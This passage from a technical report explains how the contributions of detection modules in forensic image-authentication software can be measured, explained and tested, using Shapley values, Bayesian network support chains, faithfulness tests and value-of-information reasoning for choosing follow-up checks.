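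Kyrimi and colleagues also sort findings by direction. A finding is supporting if removing it moves the conclusion towards the prior, and conflicting if removing it moves the conclusion further away. They call a supporting finding "dominant" if removing it has a larger effect than removing all the evidence, which can happen when findings offset each other. If the photograph had only the noise finding (+1.30) and the clean metadata (−0.70), removing both would shift the total by 0.60, but removing the noise finding alone would shift it by 1.30. With three or more possible conclusions, such as "authentic", "edited" and "fully AI-generated", a finding can also be "mixed", meaning that it agrees with the overall shift for some conclusions and opposes it for others.

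The scale used to express a module's effect matters too. *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) also measures a finding's effect given all the others, but in percentage points of probability. These are easier to read than logarithms, but they depend on the prior. With prior odds of 1 to 100, removing the metadata module raises the probability of manipulation from 17% to 50% (33 points), while removing the AI classifier lowers it by only 12 points. With even prior odds, the same photograph and the same findings, the classifier has the larger effect. Removing it still lowers the probability by 12 points, while removing the metadata module raises it by only 4.

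### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid choosing an order by using all of them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Here the proceeds are the total weight of evidence and the participants are the modules. The software adds the modules one at a time in some order, notes how much each changes the total on joining, does the same for every other order and takes the average. As a formula:

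φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- φᵢ is the Shapley value of module i.
- n is the number of modules, here 5.
- S is a set of modules that does not include i. The sum Σ covers every such set, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of modules in the set.
- v(S) is the result from the modules in S alone. Here it is the logarithm of their joint likelihood ratio, and it is 0 when S is empty.
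- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the amount that module i adds when the modules in S are already present.
- The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the modules in S come before i. (The factorial 5! is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, the number of orders for five modules.)

If S is empty, for instance, the fraction is 0! × 4! ÷ 5! = 24/120, because each module comes first in a fifth of the orders.

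The example needs much less work than the formula suggests. What A adds depends only on whether B is already present, and B comes before A in exactly half of the 120 orders:

- A: (60 × 1.30 + 60 × 0.40) ÷ 120 = 0.85
- B: (60 × 1.00 + 60 × 0.10) ÷ 120 = 0.55

C, D and E each add the same amount in every order, so each keeps its own weight. The table compares the three ways of measuring a contribution.

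| Module | Weight on its own | Effect of removing it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, noise | +1.30 | +0.40 | +0.85 |
| B, compression | +1.00 | +0.10 | +0.55 |
| C, metadata | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| D, AI classifier | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| E, provenance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.20 | 0.40 | 1.30 |

The actual total is 1.30. Adding up the modules' separate weights counts the overlap twice, while removing one module at a time hardly counts it at all. Shapley values split the overlap equally between the modules that share it and always add up to the total, so they are suitable for dividing a conclusion into parts.

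However, an individual Shapley value can be hard to interpret. A's value of 0.85 is halfway between what A would contribute alone and what it adds to B. Without the noise module, the likelihood ratio would fall by a factor of 2.5, not the factor of seven that a contribution of 0.85 seems to imply.

The formula also requires a result for every set of modules, including incomplete sets. This is simple with likelihood ratios, since the software leaves out the missing module's finding. For other aggregators, someone has to decide what "missing" means, and two correct calculations can give different answers. For example, dropping the provenance module from the plain average raises the score from 0.67 to 0.71, so the module appears to have lowered it by 0.04. But the module's output was 0.5, so replacing it with a neutral 0.5 changes nothing, and the module appears to have had no effect.

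A learned aggregator usually cannot run with an input missing, so explanation software substitutes values from other cases. SHAP, a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley values to machine-learning models in this way. The contributions start from a *base value*, which is the model's typical output before any information about the item is used. In *Explainable and Resilient ML-Based Physical-Layer Attack Detectors* (2025), by Knapińska and Furdek, the base value is a probability of attack of about 0.1, and each measurement moves that probability up or down. Each contribution is therefore relative to the cases that supplied the base value.

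Computing time is another limit. Five modules form 32 sets and twenty form more than a million, so software often estimates Shapley values from a sample of sets. Exact calculation remains practical for some models. In *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vela and Pellicer (2026) chose a model based on decision trees partly because SHAP can compute its values exactly, which they consider easier to defend than an approximation.

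### From low-level features to modules

Most explanation software works on the individual numbers the model receives, and one number rarely represents a whole module. A noise module might pass on the average disturbance, the largest disturbance and the size of the affected area. A classifier that reads the image directly receives millions of pixel values. An examiner can do little with the contribution of one pixel, so the software has to combine the contributions into one for each module or region.

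The obvious way to measure a module's contribution is to add the Shapley values of its features. If the noise module's three features have values of +0.50, +0.45 and −0.10, the module contributes +0.85. Grouping features this way doesn't change the overall total. But a sum can hide disagreement within a module. Two features at +0.90 and −0.90 add up to 0, as do two features that had no effect, although the examiner would probably want to look into the first pair.

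In *Explainable AI for Document Fraud Detection in Digital Forensics Using Patch-Aggregated SHAP*, Lee, Karabiyik and Rogers (2026) trained a classifier on synthetic identity documents, computed SHAP values for the input images and combined these values into patches. The resulting image shows which patches raised the classifier's score and which lowered it. An examiner can use it to choose which part of the document to inspect, but a patch's location does not by itself identify a type of trace.

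Adding up feature-level values has a less obvious problem, which is that a module can gain credit by sending more numbers. Imagine that the noise module sends its output twice, in two identical columns. This adds no information. But there are now three inputs that share evidence instead of two, and B is the first of them to arrive in only a third of the orders:

- B: (1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.10) ÷ 3 = 0.40
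- each copy of A: (1.40 − 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.50

Together, the two copies of A receive 1.00 instead of 0.85, and B's share drops from 0.55 to 0.40. Treating each module as a single participant from the start, and adding or removing all its numbers together, avoids this. That is usually the better calculation because the examiner is asking about modules, and it is much faster when there are few modules and many features.

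Readers still need to understand what a grouped figure means. Vela and Pellicer therefore relate the SHAP values of network-traffic measurements to behaviour an investigator would recognise in three kinds of attack: password guessing, port scanning and attempts to overload a service. For an image, the equivalent would be to report "noise differs in the lower left region" instead of a column name.

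### Chains of support in Bayesian networks

A list of contributions connects each finding directly to the conclusion, while a *Bayesian network* also represents the steps between them. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. For the photograph, an arrow could run from "the region was edited" to "the region was recompressed", and two more from there to the noise and compression findings. The diagram would then show that both findings depend on the same event. *A framework to explain Bayesian models* makes the general point that SHAP and similar methods can identify the most important evidence but do not show how information passes through such a network.

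INSITE traces the paths from an influential finding to the conclusion and discards any path containing a variable that the evidence hardly changes. It then removes arrows to measure how much each remaining path affects the conclusion. It highlights the paths that agree with the overall result and shades those that conflict with it, as Lacave and Díez describe. Kyrimi and colleagues simplify this by reporting only the unobserved variables closest to the conclusion. In their example, a high systolic blood pressure of 168 and a low lactate level made it more likely that the patient's tissues were receiving enough oxygen, while blood in the chest made it less likely. This shows a doctor why the first two findings counted against a clotting disorder.

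One finding can both support and contradict a conclusion, along different paths. Nyberg and colleagues' experiment used an invented skin disease that might come from visiting a certain beach or from using a certain sunscreen. Learning that someone used the sunscreen raised the probability of the disease by 28 points. The indirect path contributed +32, because sunscreen users had probably been to the beach, and the direct path contributed −4, because the sunscreen itself gave slight protection. A single bar showing +28 would hide the direct path's negative contribution. In an image case, signs of recompression might point to an edit along one path and to harmless forwarding through a messaging app along another.

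Findings can also conflict because they seldom occur together, regardless of which hypothesis each one supports. Lacave and Díez cite work by Dittmer and Jensen that detects such conflicts from the probability of all the evidence together. With the frequencies of the worked example, the noise module reacts and the compression module does not in 2.5% of manipulated images and 0.5% of authentic ones. Taken alone, the likelihood ratio of 5 would mildly support manipulation, but the combination is rare under both hypotheses, so the examiner should consider whether a module has malfunctioned or whether something happened to the file that neither hypothesis covers.

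Lawyers are more used to arguments than to probability tables. *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks* (Timmer, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) therefore converts a network into a *support graph*, a diagram of every route by which evidence could bear on one chosen question. In the paper's small example, the question is whether a suspect committed a crime, and the network also contains a motive, a psychological report on the motive, a DNA match and the possible existence of an identical twin.

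The method starts from the question of guilt and adds the variables that can bear on it directly: the motive, the DNA match and the twin. It then adds the psychological report behind the motive. It links the twin directly to guilt, rather than through the chain "a twin supports a DNA match, and a DNA match supports guilt", because a twin makes the match *less* incriminating. Once the evidence is known, the method deletes the routes that do not begin with an observed fact and calculates the strength of each remaining step. The result is an argument whose conclusion holds "because or despite" its premises, so supporting and contradicting findings stay in one statement.

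The choice of strength measure can greatly change how strong the evidence appears. Timmer and colleagues apply the method to a lawsuit over a car crash, in which the passenger blamed the driver for speeding and the driver said that the passenger had pulled the handbrake. The posterior odds against speeding were about 280,000 to 1, but the likelihood ratio of the evidence was only 2.8. Nearly all of the apparent certainty came from the network's prior assumption that speeding in that bend was very unlikely. An explanation that gave only the posterior odds would have made that certainty appear to come from the evidence.

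### When another finding reverses a contribution

The twin also shows how the meaning of one finding can depend on another. In the network of Timmer and colleagues, a suspect has a 1% probability of having an identical twin, whose DNA would certainly match. This limits the likelihood ratio of the match to about 100, a weight of 2.00. Having a twin is not evidence about guilt on its own, so its weight is 0. After a match, learning that the suspect has a twin lowers the likelihood ratio to 1, so the twin then has a weight of −2.00. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. When a finding has two possible causes, evidence for one makes the other less necessary to explain it.

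A module's contribution can change from positive to negative in the same way. Suppose that, in a different collection of images, recompression is the main reason the noise module reacts to authentic pictures. Modules A and B have the same separate likelihood ratios as before, 20 and 10, but both now react in 20% of manipulated images and 1.8% of authentic ones. Their joint likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 1.8 = 11.1, a weight of 1.05, which is less than A's weight of 1.30 alone. The compression finding alone would be evidence of manipulation, but here it provides an innocent explanation for the noise.

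The two methods then give B's contribution opposite signs. Removing B gives 1.05 − 1.30, or about −0.26 when calculated from unrounded values, so B counts as a contradicting module. The Shapley value is the average of +1.00 and −0.26, which is +0.37, so B counts as a supporting module. In general, a supporting finding becomes a contradicting one when it is more common in manipulated images overall, but more common in authentic images when only those where the other module has reacted are counted. An explanation with one signed figure per module cannot show this change. Nyberg and colleagues address the problem by describing what a finding contributes without the others, how the others change the situation, and what the finding contributes once they are known.

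### What a contribution does not establish

A contribution describes how the system reached its conclusion. Even a *faithful explanation*, one that correctly reports what drove the output, would give the noise module +0.85 whether the anomaly came from an edit or from the phone's own processing. The figure depends on the module's output and on how often that output occurred in the laboratory's known images. Calculating it doesn't involve examining the photograph again, so the figure cannot confirm that the module was right.

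A contribution also does not show that the finding caused anything. Knapińska and Furdek trained three types of classifier to detect attacks on a fibre-optic network from 31 measurements. All three had consistently achieved a balanced accuracy above 90% in earlier work, but they ranked the measurements differently for the same jamming attack. One relied mainly on six measurements, while the others drew on many more. The attack had the same physical effect on the fibre each time, so the differences in ranking reflect differences between the classifiers.

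The arrows in a Bayesian network can be misread in the same way. Lacave and Díez explain that a single arrow has no meaning on its own unless the network's builder intended it to represent a cause. Timmer and colleagues prove that their method produces the same support graph for networks whose arrows point in different directions, if the networks encode the same dependencies. A chain of support therefore shows a route for inference, which need not match the order of events.

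A module's contribution, like the likelihood ratio behind it, also holds only relative to a particular rival hypothesis. The explanations proposed by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore always contrast one answer with a stated alternative.

### A bar chart, a balance sheet and a written account

The same contributions could be shown as a bar chart of Shapley values, with A at +0.85, D at +0.60 and B at +0.55 on one side, C at −0.70 on the other, and no bar for E. An examiner could quickly see which modules contributed most and that C points the other way. Three of the four bars point to manipulation, but its probability is only 17% at prior odds of 1 to 100, and the chart does not show the prior. It also shows A and B as separate support, without indicating that they overlap.

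A balance sheet has room for both, and it can group modules that share evidence:

| For manipulation | Weight | Against manipulation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and compression, same region | 1.40 | Prior odds of 1 to 100 | 2.00 |
| AI classifier | 0.60 | Complete, consistent metadata | 0.70 |
| Total | 2.00 | Total | 2.70 |

The difference is −0.70, or odds of 1 to 5. If the expert leaves the prior to the court, she deletes that line and reports a weight of 1.30, a likelihood ratio of 20. The sheet takes longer to read than the chart, and some readers will find the prior confusing. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who were using a weight-of-evidence tool. Most could answer questions with it, but some struggled with the idea of a prior probability. Forensic examiners who rarely work with probabilities may well need more training than that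 group did.

A written account could read: "These findings are about 20 times more probable if the image was manipulated than if it is authentic. Most of the support comes from the noise and compression findings, which concern the same region and largely overlap. The metadata count against manipulation, and the missing provenance record counts neither way." Only text can easily explain why two findings belong together or how one changes the meaning of another. It is worse at conveying size, and its wording can mislead. In the sample account by Kyrimi and colleagues, a patient has an 11% likelihood of a clotting disorder, described as a "14% increase" over the average patient. The increase is relative, from a little under 10%, but a hurried reader could take it for 14 percentage points.

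Text and pictures worked about equally well in the one direct comparison. Nyberg and colleagues gave 124 people questions about two small invented networks, with a written explanation, a coloured and animated diagram, both, or neither. Most participants had little or no experience with Bayesian networks. All three kinds of explanation helped participants judge how much a finding contributed, which paths it acted through and how other findings altered its effect. The gain was 0.21 to 0.51 marks per question, out of one. The combination worked better than the diagram alone on questions about the size of contributions, and better than the text alone on questions about paths. The questions were in words, which probably favoured the text.

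None of the explanations measurably helped participants combine information about a path with an inference of their own, such as predicting the effect of a finding that the explanation had not covered. An examiner has to do something similar whenever a check reveals a new fact. The participants also read explanations written by hand for networks with a few yes-or-no variables. Nyberg and colleagues expect the approach to scale poorly, because it describes every arrow on a path and every interaction between findings.

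## When does an explanation misreport what the system did?

Suppose the software wrongly concludes that an image was manipulated and reports that the noise module contributed most to that conclusion. If the aggregator did rely mostly on the noise module, which had reacted to the phone's own processing, the explanation is faithful even though the conclusion is wrong. If the aggregator relied mainly on the AI classifier, the explanation is unfaithful.

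By checking the photograph, the examiner can discover a false noise finding that a faithful explanation has led her to, but she can't discover that an explanation is unfaithful. If the explanation cited the noise when the classifier had decided the result, she would inspect the noise and might never look at the classifier. Someone has to test the software to find that kind of error. The error matters even when the conclusion is right, because her report would give a court the wrong reasons for it.

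### The choice of baseline

Most methods calculate a contribution relative to a baseline, and changing the baseline can change the contribution's direction. For example, two laboratories might each take a plain average of the same five modules' outputs, including an AI classifier that outputs 0.80 for the same photograph. One laboratory uses authentic images as its baseline, with an average classifier output of 0.20, so the classifier contributes (0.80 − 0.20) ÷ 5 = +0.12 and is a supporting module. The other uses its past casework, which contains many fakes and has an average classifier output of 0.85, so the classifier contributes (0.80 − 0.85) ÷ 5 = −0.01 and is a contradicting module.

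Both figures are correct, and they mislead only if the report omits the baseline and a reader takes −0.01 to mean that the classifier found signs of authenticity. Calibrated likelihood ratios largely avoid this problem because they have a natural baseline of 1, which means that the finding favours neither hypothesis.

Heat maps have no such natural baseline. Integrated Gradients, a method for explaining neural networks, moves step by step from a baseline image to the real one and averages how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. It then multiplies this average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. If the baseline is black, a common choice, every black pixel scores exactly zero, however much the network depends on it, so the heat map could miss an edit in deep shadow. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues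 (2022) compared two baselines on tables of data and found that the choice affected the results but neither was reliable. They see no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

### When explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods can also give different results because they measure different things. In the worked example of overlapping modules, the two that contribute most are noise and compression when each module is weighed alone, metadata and the AI classifier when modules are removed one at a time, and noise and metadata by Shapley value. The first two methods have no top module in common, although both calculations are correct and agree on the direction of every module's contribution.

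For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six popular methods on four datasets. One model was a neural network that used only seven facts about a criminal defendant to predict whether that person would receive a high risk score. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of those facts were negatively correlated for several defendants. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

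On photographs, agreement between explanations varied with the methods and the unit they scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Methods may agree more when they score larger units, such as regions or modules, but this comparison doesn't prove it because the methods also differed.

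Some of this disagreement is harmless once the reader knows what each method measures. For example, in a weighted sum, the metadata module might have a weight of 1.0 and an output of 0.1, while the noise module has a weight of 0.5 and an output of 2.0. The Gradient method measures how strongly the sum responds to a small change in each output, so it ranks metadata first. Gradient×Input multiplies that response by the output, so it ranks noise first, by 1.0 to 0.1. Krishna and colleagues found consistently strong disagreement between these two methods.

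The practical danger is that people choose between rankings by habit. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to researchers and engineers, in 86% of answers the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. A forensic laboratory should settle on its method before casework begins, because an examiner who can choose among six rankings afterwards can probably find one that supports her opinion.

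Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a developer may have trained the model to increase it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to do this.

Retraining a model can change how an explanation ranks its inputs, even when the explanation method stays the same. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no method can rank all of them, reflect each trained model correctly and give the same ranking after retraining. If two inputs are interchangeable, each is effectively equally likely to rank higher. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

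Each of those rankings may be faithful to its own model, so this result gives no reason to distrust the explanation of one fixed aggregator. It does call for care after a software update, when the noise and compression modules could swap places in the ranking without any change in accuracy. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging contributions over 25 or more retrained models, so that interchangeable inputs come out tied. But an examiner has to explain the particular model that produced her result, not the average of a group.

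### What the impossibility theorem covers

Examiners will often want to use a contribution to predict, for example, whether the combined score would fall if the noise finding were weaker. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this inference can fail completely for methods that meet two conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and if the model is a sum of separate terms, one per input, each input's contribution must come only from its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

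In an invented example, every module's score is held fixed except noise. The combined score is 0.30 at the baseline noise score of 0.2 and 0.70 at the photograph's noise score of 0.8, so noise contributes +0.40. In one version of the aggregator, the combined score rises steadily between those two points. In another, it climbs to 0.90 at a noise score of 0.5 and then falls, perhaps because the noisiest training images were mostly dark, authentic photographs. Noise contributes +0.40 in both versions, but a slightly weaker noise finding would lower the combined score in the first and raise it in the second.

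Bilodeau and colleagues show that sufficiently flexible models always include such pairs. For any rule that predicts the model's local behaviour from contributions alone, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which random guessing also achieves. The proof assumes that:

- the input can vary continuously around its present value, although the argument extends to scores with more than a few possible values;
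- the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about;
- the model can take almost any shape made of straight segments outside that range, as ordinary neural networks can.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. Its sensitivity and specificity are the lowest values over all the models allowed, so it does not imply that SHAP misleads about every network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. They varied one input at a time to establish how the output responded, then compared this with the explanation. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods that examine only small changes sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

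The theorem can apply to a system with only five modules, because it considers one input at a time and holds even for a model with a single input. Whether it applies depends on the aggregator. It covers a neural network that merges continuous scores, but not linear rules such as a weighted sum or the addition of weights of evidence. It also does not cover a vote over yes-or-no outputs, because those outputs do not vary over a continuous range.

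Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with altered inputs instead of inferring its behaviour from contributions. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a smoothly varying model responds to ten inputs, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity. This takes little computation for most aggregators, because they have few modules, which have already processed the photograph, and only the merging has to be repeated. To show how a weaker noise finding would change the combined output, the software can vary the noise score in a hundred steps and plot the result.

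### Written reports by language models

A contribution is at least calculated from the aggregator, whereas a language model can write plausible reasons that played no part in its verdict. REVEAL's reports, for example, may describe a frequency spectrum that no module has measured. More generally, Nguyen and Stamm (2026) state in *Trustworthy Image Authentication using Forensic Knowledge Graphs* that models that process both images and text offer explanations but cannot use forensic traces reliably. When such a model mentions sensor noise, it may be repeating what forensic reports usually contain.

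Some developers add a step to check the explanation. *INSIGHT*, a system for explaining AI-generated images, has a language model write the explanation and then verifies the text for factual consistency. This check could remove a remark about a shadow that is not in the picture, but it would not show that a correctly described shadow had influenced the verdict.

A laboratory can test that influence by editing what the language model receives. If the explanation attributes the verdict mainly to the noise detector, the tester removes that detector's report and runs the model again. An unchanged verdict casts doubt on the stated reason but doesn't refute it, because an overlapping compression finding may have been enough to produce the same verdict. The tester should therefore also try removing both. With AgentFoX, running all 16 combinations of its four detectors once would take roughly seven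 minutes, but each combination needs several runs because language models can answer differently on identical input.

People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so that a system appears to rely on evidence it did not use.

### Accurate models with unstable explanations

Identifying the camera that recorded a video is a useful case because examiners know roughly what a sound method should rely on, namely traces of the camera rather than the content of the video. Veksler, Akkaya and Uluagac (2026), in *Digital Forensic AI You Can Explain*, examined two leading models for this task. They assessed the quality of the explanations and whether the most influential features stayed in the same parts of the frame or varied with the video's content. The models identified cameras accurately, but the influential features moved around the frame and depended on what had been filmed.

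This could have happened in two ways, which correspond to the two failures described at the start of this section. The models may have used the scene, in which case the explanations were faithful and exposed a bad basis for the conclusion. A model can learn to recognise places if the training videos from different cameras were filmed in different places. Mostafa, Perez-Gonzalez and Masciopinto (2025) warn in *Exploring the Pitfalls of Black Boxes in Media Forensics* that biases in experimental design can produce misleading conclusions about models of this type. Alternatively, the models may have used genuine camera traces, but the explanation method located them badly.

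Movement within the frame is the weaker warning sign, because many phones stabilise video by shifting and cropping each frame, which also shifts the traces of the sensor. Dependence on content is more concerning. A laboratory could investigate it by filming the same scenes with every camera, so that the scene no longer indicates which camera was used. If accuracy then falls sharply, the model was relying on the scene, but if accuracy holds, the explanation method may be at fault. Until this test has been done, an examiner should not present the heat map to a court as the reason for an identification.

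### Tests a laboratory can run

The most direct test is to delete a module and compare the predicted change in the conclusion with the actual one. Deleting a module means replacing its output with a neutral value, or leaving it out if the aggregator allows that. The comparison has to suit the explanation method. In the worked example, the noise module has a Shapley value of 0.85, but deleting it lowers the weight of evidence by only 0.40, so a tester who deleted nothing else would wrongly conclude that the explanation was unfaithful. The prediction and the result match only when the overlapping compression module is deleted too. With five modules, it is better to run all 32 combinations, recalculate the Shapley values exactly and compare them with the software's figures. Any large difference means an error in the software or its approximation.

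Deletion can be unreliable with learned aggregators. The aggregator may respond erratically to a neutral noise score combined with a strong compression score, because that combination may be unlike anything in its training set. Krishna and colleagues mention retraining the model without the deleted input, but this tests a different model from the one used in the case.

A second test changes the photograph slightly, for instance by re-saving it at high quality, and measures whether the explanation still lists the same items at the top. Nti (2026), in *EGAMA-RC*, defines such a measure for a system that looks for malicious software in computer memory. It is the Jaccard index, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

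J = |T(x) ∩ T(x′)| ÷ |T(x) ∪ T(x′)|

T(x) is the set of top-ranked items for the original input, and T(x′) is the set after the change. If the top three are noise, compression and AI classifier before the re-save, and noise, metadata and AI classifier after it, the sets share two of the four distinct items, so J is 0.5.

That score is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because two lists of three modules drawn at random from the same five have an average J of 0.46. The index is more informative for systems with dozens of features, and a laboratory with few modules should compare only the top one or two. J also ignores order and direction, so two lists of the same modules score 1 even if the noise module is supporting in one and contradicting in the other. Krishna and colleagues propose a stricter measure, signed rank agreement, which counts an item only if its position and direction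 match on both lists.

A stable explanation can still be unfaithful, however. Software that named the noise module for every photograph would always score 1 for stability. An explanation should also change if the re-save destroyed the noise traces and the aggregator relied on other evidence instead. A very different explanation is worrying when the modules' outputs and the combined conclusion have barely changed. Nti is similarly cautious about stability. EGAMA-RC uses measures such as confidence and disagreement between models to decide which results to accept automatically, and it records the stability of explanations only for auditing. It accepted 93% of samples with 99.86% accuracy, but this result doesn't validate the stability measure, which played no part in the decision.

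A laboratory can also plant a failure by forcing the noise module to report a strong anomaly in half of a set of authentic photographs, then record how often the explanation lists noise as the main support. If the explanation does this for 45 of the 50 photographs with the planted failure and 5 of the 50 without it, its sensitivity and specificity for this fault are both 90%. The laboratory should rerun the aggregator and, of the photographs with the planted failure, count only those in which the planted output became the largest influence. A faithful explanation would leave out the broken module if the aggregator ignored it.

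Bilodeau and colleagues ran similar experiments, comparing explanations with a known dependence. The explanations did poorly, which is a good reason to run this test before trusting SHAP on a neural aggregator.

### Aggregators that need no separate explanation

A laboratory can avoid most of these problems by choosing an additive aggregator, such as a sum of weights of evidence. The explanation then needs no approximation, and an opposing expert can repeat the sum by hand. But the explanation is exact only for the step that combines the outputs. A neural network inside the AI classifier remains opaque, and fitted weights can still divide credit arbitrarily between overlapping modules.

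An additive rule may be less accurate, but the comparison by Yu and colleagues had mixed results. AgentFoX beat a plain average on both test sets, while the gated network lost to the average on one. A plain average is also a crude additive rule, and one with fitted weights on calibrated outputs may do better.

The choice should therefore depend on how accurate each method proves to be on images like those in the laboratory's casework. If the additive rule is only a point or two less accurate, it is probably the better choice, because the examiner can defend every step of it. If it is 20 points less accurate, she would be giving faithful explanations of many more wrong conclusions. A learned aggregator would then be better, provided it merges only a few modules and the laboratory reruns it on every combination of them.

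## How does an explanation tell an expert what to check next?

The module with the largest contribution isn't always the one most worth checking. An examiner's time is limited, and for her report it matters most whether the conclusion would change if a finding proved wrong. She can use the explanation to work this out in five steps:

1. Read the contributions and note which modules overlap.
2. Recalculate the conclusion without each module, and without each overlapping group, to find the ones on which it depends.
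3. Name a check for each of these that could show the finding to be wrong.
4. Carry out the check.
5. Correct the module's input to the aggregator and recompute the conclusion.

### Findings that would change the decision

In the worked example, the combined likelihood ratio is 20 after allowing for the overlap between noise and compression. Suppose the laboratory reports support for manipulation only when the ratio is at least 10. An expert discredits a finding by showing that it is not evidence either way, for instance because the phone's own processing produced it. That finding's ratio then becomes 1.

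| Discredited finding | Calculation | Combined ratio | Reported as manipulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 × 0.2 × 4 | 20 | Yes |
| A, noise | 10 × 0.2 × 4 | 8 | No |
| B, compression | 20 × 0.2 × 4 | 16 | Yes |
| A and B together | 0.2 × 4 | 0.8 | No |
| C, metadata | 25 × 4 | 100 | Yes |
| D, AI classifier | 25 × 0.2 | 5 | No |

The metadata module has a larger contribution than the AI classifier (0.70 against 0.60, ignoring direction), but discrediting it doesn't change the decision. The metadata count against manipulation, so removing them moves the ratio further above the threshold. Discrediting the classifier alone reverses the decision, so an examiner would do better to check the classifier before the metadata, even though sorting by size would put the metadata first.

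It is better to find out how the region came to be recompressed than to test the compression and noise findings separately. Checking the compression finding alone also looks pointless, because the ratio would stay at 16, but an innocent cause shared by both findings would lower the ratio to 0.8, which slightly favours authenticity.

The recalculation has to start from the joint likelihood ratios, not from the displayed contributions. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, multiply each weight of evidence by an importance factor, which the expert can set to zero. In their example, a clinician does this when dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion has a high weight but is irrelevant to the diagnosis. This works when findings are independent, but in the photograph the noise and compression findings overlap, so subtracting the noise module's Shapley value would give a ratio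 of about 2.8 instead of 8.

The correction also depends on what the check revealed. If the compression traces exist but have an innocent cause, the expert drops the finding and the ratio is 16. If the module misread the file and the traces don't exist, the corrected output is "no earlier save", which is itself evidence. In the laboratory's known images, a noise reaction without a compression reaction has a likelihood ratio of 5, so the total falls to 4 and the decision changes after all.

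Each result can also change which finding the examiner should check next. Once she has discredited the classifier, the ratio is 5, and discrediting the metadata would raise it to 25. Checking the metadata was pointless at the start but could now reverse the decision, so she should redo the table after every check.

### Pairing findings with checks

A check is informative if its result would probably differ depending on whether the finding is genuine. For the photograph and for similar cases, the pairs might be:

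| Finding | Possible innocent cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata dates disagree | A platform rewrote the file on upload | Request the original file from the device and compare the two |
| One region shows an earlier save | The phone or an app processed that region | Send a known picture by the same route and run the module on the result |
| Noise differs in one region | The phone smoothed or merged that region | Take test pictures with the same phone, settings and light |
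| AI classifier gives a high score | The picture is unlike its training data | Run it on authentic pictures of the same source and quality |
| Provenance record is missing | An app removed it | Look for an earlier copy and validate any signature on it |
| A voice appears cloned | Music or a second speaker confused the detector | Obtain a cleaner copy, or test passages with one speaker |

*TRIED*, a set of criteria for detection tools (anlen and Wojciak, 2026), reports that several of these causes are common in practice. It draws on cases from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, through which the human rights organisation WITNESS connects fact-checkers with forensic specialists. Social media platforms re-encode files and metadata and may add data of their own. In one case, detectors gave inconclusive results on a walkie-talkie recording from the Sudanese civil war, because radio speech often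 occupies different frequencies from the speech in their training data. Studying the score more closely would not have revealed this, so an examiner needs to know what the developers trained the detector on.

It is harder to prove that a recording is authentic than to find a manipulation, because there is no anomaly to examine. When a Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake, the specialists confirmed that it was authentic but found it difficult to provide evidence. In such cases, an original file or an independent recording of the same event is likely to be more useful than another look at the modules.

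### The value of a check

The table of discredited findings shows only what happens when a check reduces a finding to nothing, but a check can also produce much stronger evidence than the module did. Clean metadata have a likelihood ratio of only 0.2 in the example, partly because people can forge them. If the witness hands over her phone and the original file on it is identical to the questioned picture, the ratio might be 0.01, which would reduce the total from 20 to 1. If the original shows something else in the suspicious region, it comes close to proving manipulation, and the modules' findings hardly matter. Following up the metadata finding may therefore be the best thing to do, even though discrediting it could not change the decision.

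Decision theorists compare such options by their *value of information*:

value of a check = (chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided) − cost of the check

The loss avoided is an average, because a changed decision is sometimes a change for the worse. Suppose the laboratory considers an average changed decision to be worth 50 hours of work. With invented chances and costs, the examiner's options might compare as follows:

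| Check | Chance of changing the decision | Cost in hours | Value in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file from the phone | 25% | 2 | 10.5 |
| Classifier on similar authentic pictures | 20% | 1 | 9 |
| Common cause of noise and compression | 30% | 8 | 7 |
| Compression finding alone | 2% | 2 | −1 |

She would request the file first, although another check is more likely to change her decision. She would then recompute everything before choosing the next check, and stop when no remaining check was worth the effort.

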